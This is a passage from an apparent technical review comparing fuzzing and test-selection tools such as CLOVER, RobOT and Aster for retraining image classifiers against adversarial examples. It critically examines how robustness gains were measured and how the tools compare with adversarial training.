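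The same work proposes contextual confidence, the average probability a network gives to a test's wrong label at several points close to the test. If the probabilities at three nearby points are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. CLOVER, the tool that uses this measure, beat random selection in all 84 comparisons, with average leads of 3.2 to 7.4 percentage points on the four networks. Changing the fuzzer to prefer low scores reduced the average gain from 55.86 to 34.65 points. Failures surrounded by other failures therefore seem more useful for retraining than failures at the edge of a wrongly labelled region.

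*Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) found instead that two uncertainty measures, DeepGini and softmax entropy, gave the best results for accuracy, computing resources and time. It compared them with neuron coverage, two kinds of surprise and random selection on five sets of images. The training data included original images as well as adversarial ones, so uncertainty could help separate difficult inputs from easy ones. In CLOVER's comparison, every candidate was already a failure, so high uncertainty could only pick out the failures that the network made with the least confidence.

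Durán and colleagues also compared ways of retraining, and recommended starting from the original network's weights and adding adversarial inputs to the training set. They measured accuracy on a test set that included examples from FGSM, iterated FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. This test set covers more kinds of attack than PGD alone, but a combined accuracy does not show how much protection the network gained against each.

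To choose adversarial inputs when a tester can only query the network, Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, train a substitute network to imitate the original's answers, then make many slightly damaged copies of the substitute. They rank an adversarial input higher if more of the copies disagree with the undamaged substitute about it. To save time, they stop running an input through further copies once a statistical test shows strong enough evidence to keep or reject it.

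Rahman and Eisty report that this ranking finds failures faster than existing methods and guides retraining effectively. An input whose label changes when the weights change slightly is probably near a decision boundary. Such an input may be good for exposing an error, but CLOVER's results suggest that failures near a boundary are less useful as training data.

### Scores from attacks on the old network

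RobOT's main experiment gave its fuzzer and ADAPT equal time to find tests, then retrained a copy of each network on what each tool had found. Averaged over four data sets and runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, robustness rose by 39.67 percentage points with RobOT's tests and 24.79 with ADAPT's. RobOT achieved this with fewer tests, 7,897 on average compared with 10,457. The table shows the 20-minute runs:

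| Data and network | RobOT: tests | RobOT: gain | ADAPT: tests | ADAPT: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 7,226 | 68.02 | 8,943 | 54.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18,527 | 69.03 | 21,872 | 27.24 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 24,864 | 39.99 | 33,692 | 34.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 4,050 | 27.36 | 6,947 | 20.54 |

Fashion-MNIST accounts for almost two-thirds of RobOT's average lead. Without it, the averages over the three running times are about 34.7 and 27.6 points.

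Wang and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples made by attacking the network under evaluation. In their experiments, however, they used one fixed set of 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD examples for each data set. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* describes RobOT's set as made by attacking the network before retraining. The gains therefore show how well the retrained network handles examples designed for the original one. The comparison may also favour RobOT, because its fuzzer follows the gradient of the loss, as FGSM and PGD do, while ADAPT is designed to activate neurons.

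CLOVER's designers scored their networks in the same way, on 20,000 FGSM and PGD examples made against each original network. The next table gives the gains in percentage points after five hours of searching and retraining on 6,000 selected tests:

| Data and network | Original clean accuracy | ADAPT | RobOT | CLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 93.77% | 60.59 | 71.68 | 83.83 |
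| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 88.98% | 31.34 | 36.11 | 50.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 88.45% | 50.72 | 48.21 | 81.22 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 61.49% | 24.38 | 31.59 | 62.98 |

The CIFAR-100 result suggests the fixed set had become too easy. A gain of 62.98 points means the network retrained with CLOVER's tests correctly classified at least 62.98% of the adversarial examples, whereas the original network had managed only 61.49% on the unaltered test images. An attack on the retrained network should make images harder to classify, so many of the old examples had probably stopped working as attacks. The fixed set may also contain a larger share of easy images than the full test set.

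Results for LeNet-5 on MNIST show how much the choice of score could matter. Yan and colleagues found 0% accuracy under PGD after retraining on coverage-guided tests. In RobOT's experiment, retraining on ADAPT's coverage-guided tests raised robustness by 54.38 points. Both used attacks of size 0.3, so attack size is unlikely to explain the difference. The two experiments used different tests and training procedures, but an attack on the retrained weights would be expected to produce the near-zero accuracies in Yan and colleagues' study.

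The perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 also differed. Yan and colleagues allowed PGD changes of about 0.031, while RobOT and CLOVER set the FGSM step to 0.01. A smaller budget weakens an attack and raises a network's score, whichever weights the attack used.

Accuracy on a fixed set of old adversarial examples measures protection against an attacker who has a copy of the original network but not the retrained one, and who reuses examples that fooled the original. It doesn't show how well the retrained network resists an attacker who can query it or access its weights.

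Further training on the original images alone changes the weights, which might be enough to stop some old adversarial examples from fooling the network. CLOVER retrains each network for 40 epochs, so a copy trained for another 40 epochs on only the original images would be a useful control.

Wang and colleagues also did the reverse, retraining networks on FGSM and PGD examples and scoring them on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Average accuracy was 72% to 80% on MNIST but 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10. Across the four data sets, accuracy was 19 to 26 points lower on the testing tools' inputs than on the FGSM and PGD set. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples from attacks alone aren't varied enough for retraining, which fits the poor results of PGD training on DeepHunter's CIFAR-10 images.

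### More tests or better tests

Tools that find more failures can also supply more training data, which makes it harder to judge the quality of their tests. *Aster* (2023), by Wang, Wei and colleagues, studies networks trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Existing fuzzers often could not find failures in these networks. In 3,000 seconds, RobOT found none for 26% to 72% of the seeds it tried, depending on the network.

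Aster alters the seed images that a fuzzer starts from. It moves each seed slightly towards images that Mixup paired it with during training, and keeps a move if it makes the network's output less like its output for the original. It repeats this in rounds, so a seed can also pick up changes from images it was only indirectly paired with. The altered image then replaces the seed, whether or not its label has changed. Over three fuzzers and four networks, the average share of seeds that produced no failure fell from 44.36% to 16.72%.

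The researchers retrained the networks on the resulting failures and scored them on fixed FGSM and PGD sets made against the original networks. These are the gains on the PGD sets with RobOT as the fuzzer and 3,000 seconds of search:

| Data | Original seeds | RobOT's outputs as seeds | Aster's seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 34.71 | 36.08 | 44.57 |
| SVHN | 10.72 | 11.40 | 13.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.07 | 36.65 | 46.25 |
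| CIFAR-100 | 13.92 | 13.44 | 18.91 |

Aster's seeds produced the largest gain in all 72 combinations of network, fuzzer, running time and attack. On average, the gain was 40% larger than with the original seeds. Aster's advantage on SVHN, for example, was 2.56 percentage points, or 24% in relative terms.

Much of this advantage could come from the amount of training data. With RobOT as the fuzzer, Aster's seeds led to 6,498 failures on average, compared with 3,568 for the original seeds. RobOT's outputs are a fairer comparison because, when used as seeds, they led to 5,635 failures. Aster's seeds led to only 15% more failures than that and still produced larger gains on all four data sets, so the amount of training data probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

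Another explanation is that Aster's images are further from the originals. Aster may move a seed by up to 0.05, and the fuzzer then has its own limit of 0.05. If the fuzzer measures from the replacement seed, the final image could be up to 0.1 from the original, twice the limit for an ordinary seed. Larger changes can expose more failures and make it less certain that the original label is still correct.

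CLOVER's experiments gave each tool the same number of selected tests to separate the quality of tests from their quantity. After five hours of search, retraining on 1,000 CLOVER tests produced an average gain of 40.32 points, and retraining on 6,000 produced 69.53. Longer searches helped only when the test set was large. Extending the search from half an hour to five hours raised the average gain from 6,000 tests by almost nine points but lowered the gain from 1,000 tests by about two.

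### How adversarial training compares

RobOT's comparison with ADAPT used a single round of test generation and retraining, but its full procedure repeats these steps, which makes it closer to adversarial training. It generates tests against the current weights and retrains the network until robustness reaches a chosen target. With shorter rounds, this approaches the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, which attacks the current network at every training step.

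Adversarial training attacks every image again in each epoch, which requires a lot of computation. With 50,000 images, 40 epochs and ten PGD steps per attack, it computes 20 million attack gradients, in addition to the gradients that update the weights. Attacking each image only once would require 500,000 attack gradients.

Adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy. In the CLOVER experiments, ResNet-20's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.45% to 84.26% when adversarial examples replaced half the images in each training batch, and to 81.58% when they replaced all of them. The drop was much larger for LeNet-5 on SVHN, where replacing all the images lowered clean accuracy by more than 70 points.

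Networks trained this way can withstand the test generators without being robust to other attacks. On one such CIFAR-10 network, neither RobOT nor ADAPT found a failure in five hours, or in 24 hours with double the perturbation budget. Yet CLOVER found more than 5,000 failures in five hours, and the network's published accuracy was 82.88% on clean images but 50.60% under PGD. The budgets may have differed, but a tester who relied only on RobOT or ADAPT could easily have overestimated the network's robustness.

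Adversarial training can also protect a network against a different method of searching for the same kind of input change, as it did against DeepSearch's black-box search. It protects less well against DeepHunter's images.

### Retraining on concolic samples

In the 2018 DeepConcolic paper, Sun and colleagues generate adversarial examples but report no retraining on them, so the paper doesn't show whether training on them makes a network more robust. Results from other generators may not apply, because concolic tools produce different kinds of failure.

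DeepConcolic looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen activation pattern, and PyCT stops as soon as the label changes. Neither maximizes the loss within the perturbation budget. If the adversarial samples they find tend to be close to a decision boundary, CLOVER's results suggest that those samples would be less useful for retraining than PGD examples. PyCT also changes only a few pixels, while PGD can change all of them slightly, so training on PyCT's samples may do little to protect a network against PGD.

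Speed is another obstacle. CLOVER's smallest training sets had 1,000 tests. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured on their smaller convolutional network, PyCT with 32 pixels would take about 88 hours to find 1,000 failures, not counting unsuccessful searches. DeepConcolic would take about 90 days on one machine if every unsuccessful search used its full ten minutes. The gradient attack in Lin and colleagues' MNIST experiment would take less than two minutes.
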